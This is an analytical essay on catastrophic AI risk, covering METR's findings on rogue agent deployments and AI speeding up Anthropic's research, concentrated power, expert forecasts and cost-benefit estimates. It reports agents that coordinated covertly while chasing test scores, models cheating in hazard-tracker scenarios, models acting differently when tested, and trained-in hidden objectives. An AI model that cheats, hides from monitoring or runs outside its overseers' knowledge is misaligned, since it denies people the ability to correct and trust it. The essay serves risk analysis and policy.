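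In the spring, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a "minimal rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without people's knowledge.

Starting such a group is much easier than keeping it going against determined opposition. The Hugging Face attack wound down as the agents' runs ended, and the evidence suggests they were pursuing test scores, with no sign of a lasting plan to gain power. To survive a real attempt at shutdown, agents would need secure access to computers and money, and a way to keep evading everyone trying to find them. Models from 2025 couldn't reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computing. Developers can also stop agents earlier by limiting what they may do and watching them closely.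 Some experts expect these measures to be enough or doubt that AI will ever have the necessary abilities, while others consider human extinction plausible.

### AI that speeds up the making of its successors

Faster AI research could cause harm indirectly, by producing the abilities that other routes to harm still require before people have tested for them or built defences. This starts when AI does enough research to speed up the development of the next model. That model is then a better researcher, and progress keeps accelerating if these gains outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

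METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best evidence that AI has begun to speed up its own development. Over 11 weeks, METR reviewed internal data on performance, computing and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that models were improving about twice as fast as before. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and is 1.4 times when METR includes models from other companies. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI's help. As with METR's time horizons, much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

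*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) points out that the public usually has to rely on AI companies for such information. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, though companies give it free use of their models.

If the overall pace of AI progress has doubled, AI must have much more than doubled researchers' output. Cotra (2026), who had not seen the unredacted evidence, explains why with a simple model in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. An AI system's capability depends on the computing power used to train it multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so the growth rates of the two add up. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of growth a year. If computing power still contributes one, software has to contribute three for the total to rise from two to four.

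Software progress in turn depends on research labour, *L*, and on computing power for experiments, *E*. If they are equally important, then

$$\text{software progress} \propto L^{0.5} \times E^{0.5}$$

Tripling software progress would take nine times as much labour with no extra computing power for experiments. Cotra estimates that the labour needed is roughly four to nine times as much, and perhaps ten once ideas become harder to find. Anthropic's employees informally estimate that internal models make them about 12 times as productive. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

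The result changes considerably if experiments also received more computing power. If *E* triples in the same equation, *L* only has to triple too. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers have become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more computing power. Accounting for this extra computing power reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. Regulators could also break the chain at this point, since they could restrict computing power for research even if they couldn't restrict researchers' ideas.

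Agents also lack good research judgment, so adding more of them won't help much if the people who supply that judgment can't keep up. Companies could also decide to slow down, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to do in September. METR was still measuring Anthropic's acceleration at the time.

Faster AI research could also help defenders by producing better security tools or ways to detect hidden goals. But much of defence depends on people changing laws, replacing equipment and learning new procedures, and these don't speed up just because research inside an AI company does.

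### Power in few hands

Rulers have always depended on soldiers, police and officials who might refuse their orders. AI could reduce that dependence. A small group with much better AI than anyone else could use it to gain wealth or military strength, replace people who might resist, and then make its own power permanent. Barnett and Scher list such authoritarian lock-in as one of four main dangers of advanced AI, alongside loss of control, misuse and war.

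Gaining control of major institutions may not require a conspiracy. In 2024, Bengio and colleagues warned that competition could force companies, governments and armed forces to hand important work to AI and cut back on human checks. Whoever controlled the AI would then control much of what those institutions did.

Tests of models provide little evidence about this route, because the outcome depends so much on politics. The most relevant technical evidence is about tampering with a model's training to give it a hidden objective. Researchers have trained models to follow simple hidden objectives, but nobody has shown that a small group could secretly do this to a leading company's most capable model. Some researchers expect security measures to prevent such tampering, while others expect hidden objectives to become harder to detect as models improve.

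The risk of concentrated power depends more on how far the leading group's AI is ahead of everyone else's than on the absolute level of capability. Ten rival organisations with excellent models could restrain one another, while a single government with merely good models might dominate opponents who had none. Outside audits, divided control over training and laws that keep humans in charge of the use of force could prevent a lead in AI from turning into concentrated power.

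Some of these protections make misuse harder to prevent. Giving everyone access to powerful models would reduce a leading group's advantage, but would also give those models to people who want biological weapons. Barnett and Scher rate a US government project to dominate AI as low in misuse risk but high in risk of harmful lock-in. They rate continued private development under light regulation as high in misuse risk and moderate in lock-in risk. Treating advanced AI as having a single worst case therefore obscures the trade-off between misuse and lock-in.

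### Why stronger models don't always behave worse

Recent tests show that more capable models do not always misbehave more, so a new generation is not necessarily more dangerous in every respect. However, Bengio and colleagues cite early evidence that more capable systems are more likely to exploit flaws in how developers reward them.

In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often AI agents cheat in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest public models, cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, compared with 4.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 8.0 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9 percent, and Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of Google's lighter models, in 62.8 percent. Differences this large among models of the same period suggest that developers' training choices greatly affect how often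 a model cheats.

A low cheating rate is less reassuring when a company runs many agents. If each run has an independent 0.8 percent chance of cheating, the chance of at least one case in 100 runs is 55 percent. But agents that can communicate aren't independent. In the Hugging Face case, one agent set up the main message board, and more than 50 others joined within a few hours. Most cheating on tests is harmless, so the rates are a poor guide to how bad the worst run could be. A highly capable model that rarely misbehaves could do more damage than a weak one that cheats constantly.

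### Why the worst case can jump

Many measured abilities improve fairly smoothly, but the danger can still rise abruptly because each route to harm has several steps that must all succeed. If an agent has to complete ten steps and has the same independent chance of success, *p*, at each, its chance of completing them all is *p*¹⁰. That is about 0.1 percent when *p* is 50 percent, 11 percent when *p* is 80 percent, and 60 percent when *p* is 95 percent. An improvement from 80 to 95 percent on each step might look modest on a benchmark, but it makes the agent more than five times as likely to complete all ten. Real agents can retry failed steps and real defenders can respond, so the actual numbers would differ.

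Gaining a single missing ability can change the worst case even more sharply. If an attacker can't produce a pathogen, better advice about every other step achieves nothing, but all of that advice starts to matter once they can. Years without a catastrophe are therefore weak evidence about a system that can do one more thing than its predecessors.

The jump can happen without training a new model. Soon after GPT-4 appeared, developers adapted it to browse the web and carry out chemistry experiments. In the Hugging Face case, agents working together reached milestones that none could have reached alone. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) define frontier AI without a fixed compute threshold because its boundary shifts with technical progress and with the tools and permissions people give it. They also caution that the conditions that could trigger a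 catastrophe are still poorly understood.

The second premise is therefore right that the worst case gets worse as capability grows, but the increase probably comes in steps that nobody can reliably predict. Loss of control is the clearest example. Robodebt's averaging formula could ruin lives, but the government could always have switched it off. With a system that can plan, deceive people and copy itself, losing that ability becomes possible, however unlikely.

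### What it means to call a model safe

A developer who calls a model safe may mean that it lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe, or that it has some dangerous abilities but its behaviour and safeguards make disaster unlikely. Companies moved from the first claim towards the second in 2025, when they added safeguards because they couldn't rule out that their models could help with biological weapons.

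In a 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues noted that a test can show that a model has a dangerous ability but can't reliably rule one out, since the ability may appear in a slightly different setting or after further training. They concluded that important decisions need large safety margins. Ruling out dangerous abilities has since become harder because models now often recognise when they are being tested and may behave differently in use.

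Claims about safeguards hold only if the safeguards stay in place. A company can monitor a model on its own servers and cut off a suspicious user. It cannot do either with an open-weight model that someone has downloaded and runs privately. Users can also remove the safeguards built into such a model.

A model can also pose little risk today and still be a reason for alarm. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI-driven acceleration. In an amended securities filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for accelerated progress, based on its overall pace and what it expected from future models.

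A statement that a model is safe is of little use to a regulator without details of which tools and permissions the tests included and which safeguards the result relies on. Changing any of these could make the result irrelevant, even if the model stays the same.

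## How likely experts think catastrophe is

Researchers can't estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe by counting past ones, because there haven't been any. The figures people quote are experts' estimates, which range from about one in five to one in 10,000 for the years to 2030. Someone could use that range to justify almost any policy. Some of the spread reflects real disagreement, but much of it comes from differences in the questions experts were asked.

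### The Delphi study

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 AI risks using the judgments of 272 experts from 37 countries. It used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. There were three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. The risks came from an existing catalogue and ranged from discrimination and loss of privacy to AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one.

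For each risk, experts split 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each was within five years. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it involved, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something less tangible, such as democracy. They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations continue their existing practices but add no new protections specific to AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

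These five risks had the highest average severity under business as usual:

| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | 95% interval | Chance with mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
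| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers harm from abilities such as deception or weapons design, whether the cause is misuse, misaligned goals or an accident. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers only deliberate attacks using AI. A case where a model helped someone make a biological weapon could fall under either. "Competitive dynamics" means a race that leads companies or states to release unsafe systems.

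The risks most closely tied to capability have the largest chance of catastrophe, as expected if the argument for putting advanced systems first is right. Yet mean severity barely differs among the five risks, because the levels on the severity scale are equally spaced. Moving one percentage point of probability from "severe" to "catastrophic" raises the mean by only 0.01. If the severe outcome would kill 1,000 people and the catastrophic one a million, the same move adds about 10,000 expected deaths. The chance of catastrophe is therefore the more useful column for judging worst cases.

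Even that column doesn't give a firm order, because the interval for false information overlaps the one for dangerous capabilities. The intervals also show only how much the averages might change with a different sample of similar experts, not how wrong the experts as a group might be.

Experts expected mitigation to make every risk less severe. The estimated chance of catastrophe fell most for risks that started high, by about ten percentage points for dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics and nine for weapons and cyberattacks. For AI misalignment, it fell by eight points, to 9 percent. But with mitigation, the chance was still 12 percent for environmental harm, the same as for dangerous capabilities, and 11 percent for inequality and unemployment. Sensible precautions would therefore remove most of the gap between the capability-related risks and the others.

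Those large reductions are only weak evidence that effort does the most good when advanced systems are put first. A risk that starts at 21 percent has more room to fall than one that starts at 12 percent, and Saeri and colleagues could not separate this effect from a real difference in how easily the risks can be reduced. They didn't specify the mitigations, so each expert may have imagined different policies, and they didn't ask which measures would work or what they would cost.

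Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe under business as usual, and all 24 at least 5 percent even with mitigation. These figures are startling for a five-year period, but easier to understand given that the financial threshold for catastrophe is $100 billion, less than the damage done by Hurricane Katrina. US agencies value the prevention of one death at roughly $10 million, which makes a million deaths equivalent to about $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold. An expert who gave fraud or unemployment a 10 percent chance of catastrophe may have been thinking of a very expensive problem with few deaths. The 21.5 percent for dangerous capabilities is likewise not the chance that AI kills a million people by 2030.

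### Forecasting tournaments

A tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2022 produced much lower figures. Its 169 participants included experts on particular risks and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics over short periods. They debated in teams for months, with prizes for good written arguments. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, says it defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of humanity, or about 800 million people, within five years.

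The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, industry leaders and superforecasters. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the panel's forecasts from May and June 2026, using the same death toll. Panellists answered separately for a slow scenario, in which AI remains a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which by 2030 AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The table shows the median chance of a catastrophe caused by AI.

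| Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Experts, 2026, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, 2026, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The tournament defined extinction as a population below 5,000. The 29 AI experts gave it a median probability of 3 percent by 2100, and the superforecasters gave it 0.38 percent. People often wrongly quote the 3 percent as the view of "forecasters". Much of the superforecasters' doubt was practical. They argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard to organise, that some people live very remotely, and that the rest would fight back. Those who were more worried answered that an AI might find many possible methods and need only one to succeed.

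Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked for decades, so on long-range questions the institute rewarded participants for predicting what the others would forecast. Participants who did this well tended to give lower estimates of risk. Among the AI experts, the top fifth gave a median of 3 percent for a catastrophe by 2100, compared with 12 percent for all the AI experts. But that top fifth was only five people, and skill at predicting other people's forecasts may have little to do with accuracy about AI.

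A better check is how the participants did on questions with known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, so the results give no reason to prefer either group's forecasts of catastrophe. Both groups also underestimated AI progress. Since forecasters generally expect faster progress to be more dangerous, this is some reason to suspect that both groups' forecasts of catastrophe were too low.

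In the 2026 panel, the median expert's forecast of catastrophe was five times as high under rapid AI progress as under slow progress for 2050 and 2100, and more than 12 times as high for 2030. Panellists explained that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before one large enough to kill a tenth of humanity occurred.

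Experts consider smaller disasters far more likely. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters, who are usually less worried, put it at 70 percent, while members of the public said 35 percent. Forecasters most often named cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure as the causes. Even an AI system that isn't especially advanced could cause an error in a power grid's software if it had an important job there.

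### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys of AI researchers have larger samples but require much less thought from each respondent. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading venues. The median researcher gave about a 5 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Between 38 and 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance, depending on the wording of the question. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) cites the 2024 round of the survey, in which more than half of 1,580 researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance to extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. He argues that companies didn't invent the worry to sell products, since most of the respondents were academics.

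*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) seems to report the opposite result. In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers what one thing most worried them about AI. In a sample of 4,260 people, only 3 percent of responses named existential risk, and another 4 percent named the alignment and control of AI. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6 percent, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs. They conclude that most researchers see AI as a normal technology, and that policymakers should work on risks the public already cares about instead of speculating about future ones.

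The two results are compatible. A researcher can think there is a 10 percent chance of human extinction and still worry most about fraud, perhaps because fraud is already happening. The question asked only for a top worry, so the answers don't show how many people would put extinction second. Someone who wrote "malicious use" might have had a pandemic in mind. The 3 percent is good evidence that extinction doesn't dominate researchers' thinking, but weak evidence about how likely they think it is.

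Both surveys also had low response rates, 7.6 percent for O'Donovan and colleagues and about 15 percent for the 2023 survey. When AI Impacts, the group behind the 2023 survey, announced its results, a commenter pointed out that researchers who find AI risk uninteresting may not have opened the invitation. The commenter acknowledged that the group had taken steps against this bias and had found no sign of it in the answers to individual questions.

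### Why the numbers differ so widely

All three estimates run to 2030, but the Delphi study's 21.5 percent is about 60 times the tournament experts' 0.35 percent and more than 2,000 times the superforecasters' 0.01 percent. The most obvious cause is that the tournament sets a higher threshold for a catastrophe. It requires about 800 times as many deaths as the Delphi study's threshold, and financial losses can't count in place of deaths, however large they are.

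Ordinary crime might even be enough to meet the financial threshold. Losses from cyber-enabled crime reported to the FBI came to nearly $21 billion in 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, and five years at that rate would exceed $100 billion. AI causes only part of these losses, and some experts may have been thinking of a single event, but anyone who counted total losses over five years could easily arrive at a high probability.

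Saeri and colleagues report means, while the tournament and the 2026 panel report medians. If five people put a risk at 1, 1, 2, 6 and 50 percent, the median is 2 percent and the mean is 12 percent. Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed most about the probability of extreme outcomes, so a few very high answers could have raised the means substantially.

The answer format may also have affected the estimates. People who divide a total among listed categories tend to drift towards equal shares, which for five levels of harm would be 20 percent each. Dividing 100 points also makes it easier to express a 5 or 20 percent chance than a chance of one in 10,000. This might partly explain why no risk fell below 5 percent, even with mitigation.

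Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of experts could also have made the estimates too high. The Delphi participants specialised in AI risk, some had put themselves forward, and each rated risks in their own area. As a rough comparison, the 2026 panel's forecasters gave a one-in-four chance of an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2031. That figure may assume that such an event happens by 2050, as their other date estimates do. If so, the median expert's overall chance by 2031 is only about 15 percent. The Delphi experts thought catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone was more likely than that. Their definition also includes intangible harm, so the comparison isn't exact, but the choice of experts probably accounts for some of the gap.

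### What people really disagree about

Some of the disagreement remains even when everyone answers the same question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in which 22 people with opposing views tried to work out why they differed. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, more than 160 times the sceptical group's 0.12 percent. Months of structured discussion brought the two groups little closer.

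In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the source of such differences in interviews from Lex Fridman's science and technology podcast. They used several language models to break each speaker's argument into premises and classify them as current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions or values. On existential risk, opposing speakers rarely disagreed about current facts or what is worth protecting. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now. They disagree about how fast its abilities will grow and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun expects defences to develop alongside each new danger, while Yampolskiy argues that permanent control would require software that never has a bug.

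Podcast guests aren't a representative sample, and speakers often leave their values unstated, so the language models had to infer many of them. Still, the result agrees with that of the adversarial collaboration. But Koçak and colleagues studied arguments about how dangerous AI is, and a disagreement about which danger to address first could depend much more on values. They found something similar for AI companionship, where speakers could agree that a chatbot made people less lonely but disagree about whether that was good.

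### Opinion or measurement

Many critics object to asking for these probabilities at all. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that treating researchers as experts on the future hides how uncertain and divided they are. The machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven, who took part in one of the AI Impacts surveys and later regretted it, complains in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the questions didn't specify how or when extinction would happen, or what the AI could do. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replies that it is still worth knowing whether most researchers consider extinction a serious concern.

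The critics are right that these numbers differ from an engineer's estimate of how often a type of valve fails, because forecasters of an AI catastrophe have no past cases to count. Skill in building AI models also doesn't obviously help anyone predict how governments would respond to a disaster. Reporting the result as 21.5 percent rather than "perhaps a fifth" suggests more precision than any forecaster has.

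Waiting won't settle most of this disagreement, because reaching 2030 without a catastrophe would fit the 0.01 and 0.35 percent forecasts almost equally well. The Delphi figures are easier to test. If 18 risks each had an independent 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be about 85 percent. The risks are surely not independent, and Saeri and colleagues warn against combining them this way, but five years without a catastrophe would still be some evidence against their panel's estimates.

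The usual reply to the critics is that policy can't avoid an estimate, because any decision about spending implies one. Suppose a $100 million programme would cut by a tenth the chance of a catastrophe that would do $10 trillion of damage. Measured by expected loss, the programme is worthwhile if the chance of that catastrophe is above one in 10,000. A government that rejects it as too expensive is acting as if the chance is lower, even if no official has ever written down a number. (How much weight so small a chance deserves is a further question.)

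In *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, reports on its survey of national security leaders. Of those surveyed, 61 percent thought the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe had reached or passed the threshold they would set for continuing to push for US leadership in AI.

Officials need some estimate of the chance of catastrophe, but that doesn't mean they should take it from a survey. They could start with evidence about particular routes to disaster, such as whether a novice with AI help can complete laboratory work or how long agents can evade monitoring, and use expert opinion for the steps that nobody can test. Surveys are most useful for showing which estimates informed people consider reasonable. For example, nearly all of them, including the sceptics, would disagree with an official who treated the chance of catastrophe as zero.

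### Which rankings survive

The most robust result is that forecasters, both sceptical and worried, expect more capable AI to be more dangerous. In a follow-up to the 2022 tournament, superforecasters raised their median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 from 0.225 to 1 percent when assuming that AI able to replace human labour cheaply arrives by 2070. AI experts raised theirs from 2 to 6 percent. This agreement supports the premise that greater capability makes the worst case worse, though perhaps less strongly than it seems to, since both groups had read many of the same arguments.

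The risk from weapons and cyberattacks and the risk from centralised power both rank high on more than one measure. When Saeri and colleagues let all their experts choose three top concerns from the full list, 26.8 percent chose weapons and cyberattacks and 23.5 percent chose the centralisation of power. Disinformation came third with 22.1 percent, followed by dangerous capabilities with 21.6 percent. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth among the experts' concerns but twentieth by severity, so even one panel's priorities depend on the question it is asked.

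None of this shows that advanced systems should rank above current ones, because the researchers sorted risks by type of harm, not by the system that causes it. A criminal can carry out a cyberattack with a model already on sale, and a future model could make inequality much worse.

Forecasters also didn't allocate resources by the size of each risk alone. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was about twice as likely as one from AI. But both they and the experts gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 and of 100 new researchers. When the superforecasters divided $50 billion in a hypothetical world with no existing spending on preventing catastrophes, their final answers gave nuclear risk the most. Hadshar suggests they saw AI risk as underfunded at current spending levels. The same reasoning could favour either advanced or current AI systems,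 depending on which has fewer people working on its dangers.

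## How much weight a possible catastrophe should carry

The third premise is that policy should give worst cases heavy weight even when they are unlikely. The usual way to decide how much weight is to calculate expected loss, the sum of each possible harm multiplied by its probability. An unlikely outcome can account for most of this sum if the harm is large enough. A government can compare programmes by how much each would reduce expected loss, but to compare that reduction with a programme's cost, it has to put a price on harm, including death.

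### What a small cut in the risk is worth

US agencies price deaths using the value of a statistical life, which they derive from what people pay, or give up in wages, for small reductions in their own risk of dying. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,420 to lower that risk by one in 10,000, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation currently uses that figure, which it updates for changes in prices and incomes (*Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis*, 2021). The Department of Health and Human Services uses a central figure of $14.1 million, within a range from $6.6 million to $21.5 million (Kearsley, *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*, 2026).

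About 340 million people live in the United States, so valuing each life at $14.2 million gives a total of $4.8 quadrillion. A 0.1 percentage point cut in the chance that all of them die is then worth $4.8 trillion. A $10 billion programme would break even if it cut that chance by about 2.1 in a million.

If the government spent the same $10 billion on the harms of current AI, it would break even by preventing about 700 deaths. The two targets are the same, because 2.1 millionths of 340 million people is about 700. Changing the value placed on a life would change both targets equally, so it can't favour either programme.

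The method is biased against some present harms, because many of them aren't deaths. Standard cost-benefit analysis treats money that moves from one person to another as a transfer, with no net loss to society. Most of the A$751 million that Australia's government wrongly collected under Robodebt would count as a transfer, even though it came from poor families. An analyst can give more weight to poor people's losses or put a monetary value on distress, but someone has to choose those numbers.

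### Whether anyone can know the size of the cut

An evaluator could check whether a programme against present harms had prevented 700 deaths. If a problem kills about 10,000 people a year, chance alone typically changes the yearly total by about 100, so a fall of 700 would stand out. The government could also start the programme in some regions before others and compare them.

Nobody can run a trial to measure how much a programme reduces the risk of human extinction, so an analyst has to multiply guesses. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of a fatal loss of control of AI, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that a $10 billion research programme would prevent it. The programme then cuts the risk by 10 in a million and easily passes a cost-benefit test. If both guesses are three times too high, it cuts the risk by only 1.1 in a million and fails.

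The programme might also make things worse, for instance if safety research helped companies build more dangerous systems. Suppose it would either cut or raise the risk by ten in a million. To break even, it would need at least a 60 percent chance of cutting the risk. Reaching even that modest level of confidence requires some reason to think the programme works, beyond the size of the disaster it is meant to prevent.

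One response is to leave out benefits that nobody can estimate well. In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that it would stop putting a dollar value on certain health effects of ozone and fine particles. According to The Regulatory Review's *Valuing and Devaluing Regulatory Benefits* (2026), the agency cited uncertainty in the estimates and in effect valued these benefits at zero. But zero is also an estimate, and usually a bad one when there is good reason to expect some benefit. If agencies applied this rule to AI, they would assign no benefit to almost any programme meant to prevent a catastrophe that had never happened.

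### The case from present lives alone

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more spending on prevention, even if it gives no weight to future generations. They consider nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI together, and define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. Using estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, they put the chance of such a catastrophe at about 1.85 percent per decade. That gives an average American about a 1 percent chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

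They propose a set of measures that includes prototype vaccines, monitoring of waste water for new pathogens, steps to reduce nuclear risk, and research on AI safety and governance. They expect it all to cost less than $400 billion over a decade. Their cautious calculation of the benefit has four steps:

1. The measures cut the chance of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points.
2. At least five in nine people would die in one, so among 330 million Americans the cut saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
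3. At $7 million per life, the bottom of the transport department's range for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the benefit arrives only after ten years, discounting it by 7 percent a year leaves $646 billion.

About 80 percent of this benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans who are already alive. With inputs that Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, including a cut in risk of half a percentage point, the benefit is more than 20 times the cost. But if a year of healthy life is worth $100,000, another common measure, the cautious estimate of the benefit is $412 billion, barely above the cost.

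The argument depends mainly on the first step. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a huge set of worlds that match everything we know about our own. They think the measures would plausibly prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. Nobody can check this modest-sounding claim by sampling those worlds.

Biology provides a firmer starting point because pandemics have a historical record. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century. Cutting the yearly chance of one from 1 percent to 0.8 percent would justify spending $32 billion a year, without any forecast of an unprecedented event. AI has no such record and accounts for at most $10 billion of the proposed spending, so the AI measures could fail a cost-benefit test even if the full set of proposals passes. On the same cautious assumptions, the AI measures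 would have to cut the chance of a global catastrophe by about 15 in a million to justify their cost.

### How much to spend on AI in particular

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones applies similar reasoning to AI alone. He starts with the pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP in lost activity to limit a disease with a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. Many experts think AI is at least that dangerous, so a comparable effort might be worthwhile.

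In Jones's model, people decide what share of their income to spend on reducing a one-time risk of extinction. The baseline assumes that:

- the risk is 1 percent over ten years if nobody spends anything;
- spending could remove at most half of it;
- spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part;
- a life is worth $10 million, or about 180 years of an average American's consumption;
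- future generations have no value.

The model's result is 15.8 percent of GDP a year for a decade. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different inputs. The average result was 8.1 percent of GDP. About 65 percent of runs gave at least 1 percent, but a third gave zero.

These answers look much too high for the inputs. Jones values eliminating all the removable risk at 60 percent of one year's GDP, after discounting and allowing for people being ten years older when the danger arrives. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years would total 158 percent of one year's GDP and, by Jones's figures, would remove only two thirds of that risk.

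The problem seems to be how the March 2025 draft treats time. In its approximate form, the condition for spending anything is

$$\xi \times T \times \text{WTP} > 1$$

where ξ is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove, *T* is the number of years of spending, and WTP is what people would pay to remove all of it, as a share of a year's GDP. The baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so spending looks well worthwhile. But *T* credits the spending with ten years of effect, while the cost side includes only one year of expense. If both sides cover the same period, *T* drops out and the result is 0.3. On the baseline inputs, the best amount to spend would then be nothing.

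This correction doesn't defeat the case for spending, because the assumption about effectiveness is a pessimistic guess. That assumption implies that the first $10 billion would cut the risk of extinction by about 1.2 in a million, a little over half of what the programme in the worked example needs. Shulman and Thornley assume that their $400 billion would achieve about 20 times as much as the same sum would in Jones's baseline, though against a wider set of dangers. These economists and philosophers value lives in much the same way, but their results differ because they disagree about how much safety a dollar can buy.

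### Adding future generations

Longtermists believe that the long-run future should matter a great deal in decisions today, mainly because so many people may live in it. In 2013, Nick Bostrom calculated that if a billion people lived on Earth at any time for another billion years, each for a century, there would be 10¹⁶ future lives. Cutting the chance of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million lives in expectation. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill estimate that early efforts to detect dangerous asteroids cost 14 cents per expected life saved. They put the number of future lives at 10³⁶ if humanity settles the Milky Way.

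With stakes this large, almost any plausible reduction in the risk outweighs the benefits of any programme for people alive today. On Bostrom's figure, the $10 billion programme would match the one that saves 700 lives if it cut the chance of extinction by seven in 100 trillion.

Shulman and Thornley, who are sympathetic to longtermism, think this argument has implications that a democracy would not accept. A government that followed it would have to raise taxes, cut pensions and medical care, and perhaps build sealed underground colonies for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would soon remove it. They suggest that governments should instead count what citizens are willing to pay for the sake of the future. If Americans would give an average of $5 a year, that would justify spending $1.65 billion a year on projects such as refuges where survivors could rebuild.

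In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that creating more happy lives is good, but objects that the usual calculations leave out most of what could go wrong after this century. For humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of surviving another billion years, the risk of extinction would have to average less than about two in a million per century. Many longtermists put the risk for this century alone at 15 to 20 percent.

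Removing one danger is also worth less when others remain. Thorstad reworked an estimate for a $250 billion biosecurity programme that would cut biological risk by 1 percent. One version of the original estimate put the cost at $18 to $50 per year of life saved. If total existential risk is 20 percent per century and the programme only helps this century, the cost rises to $35,000 to $100,000. Good global health charities can save a year of life for about $100.

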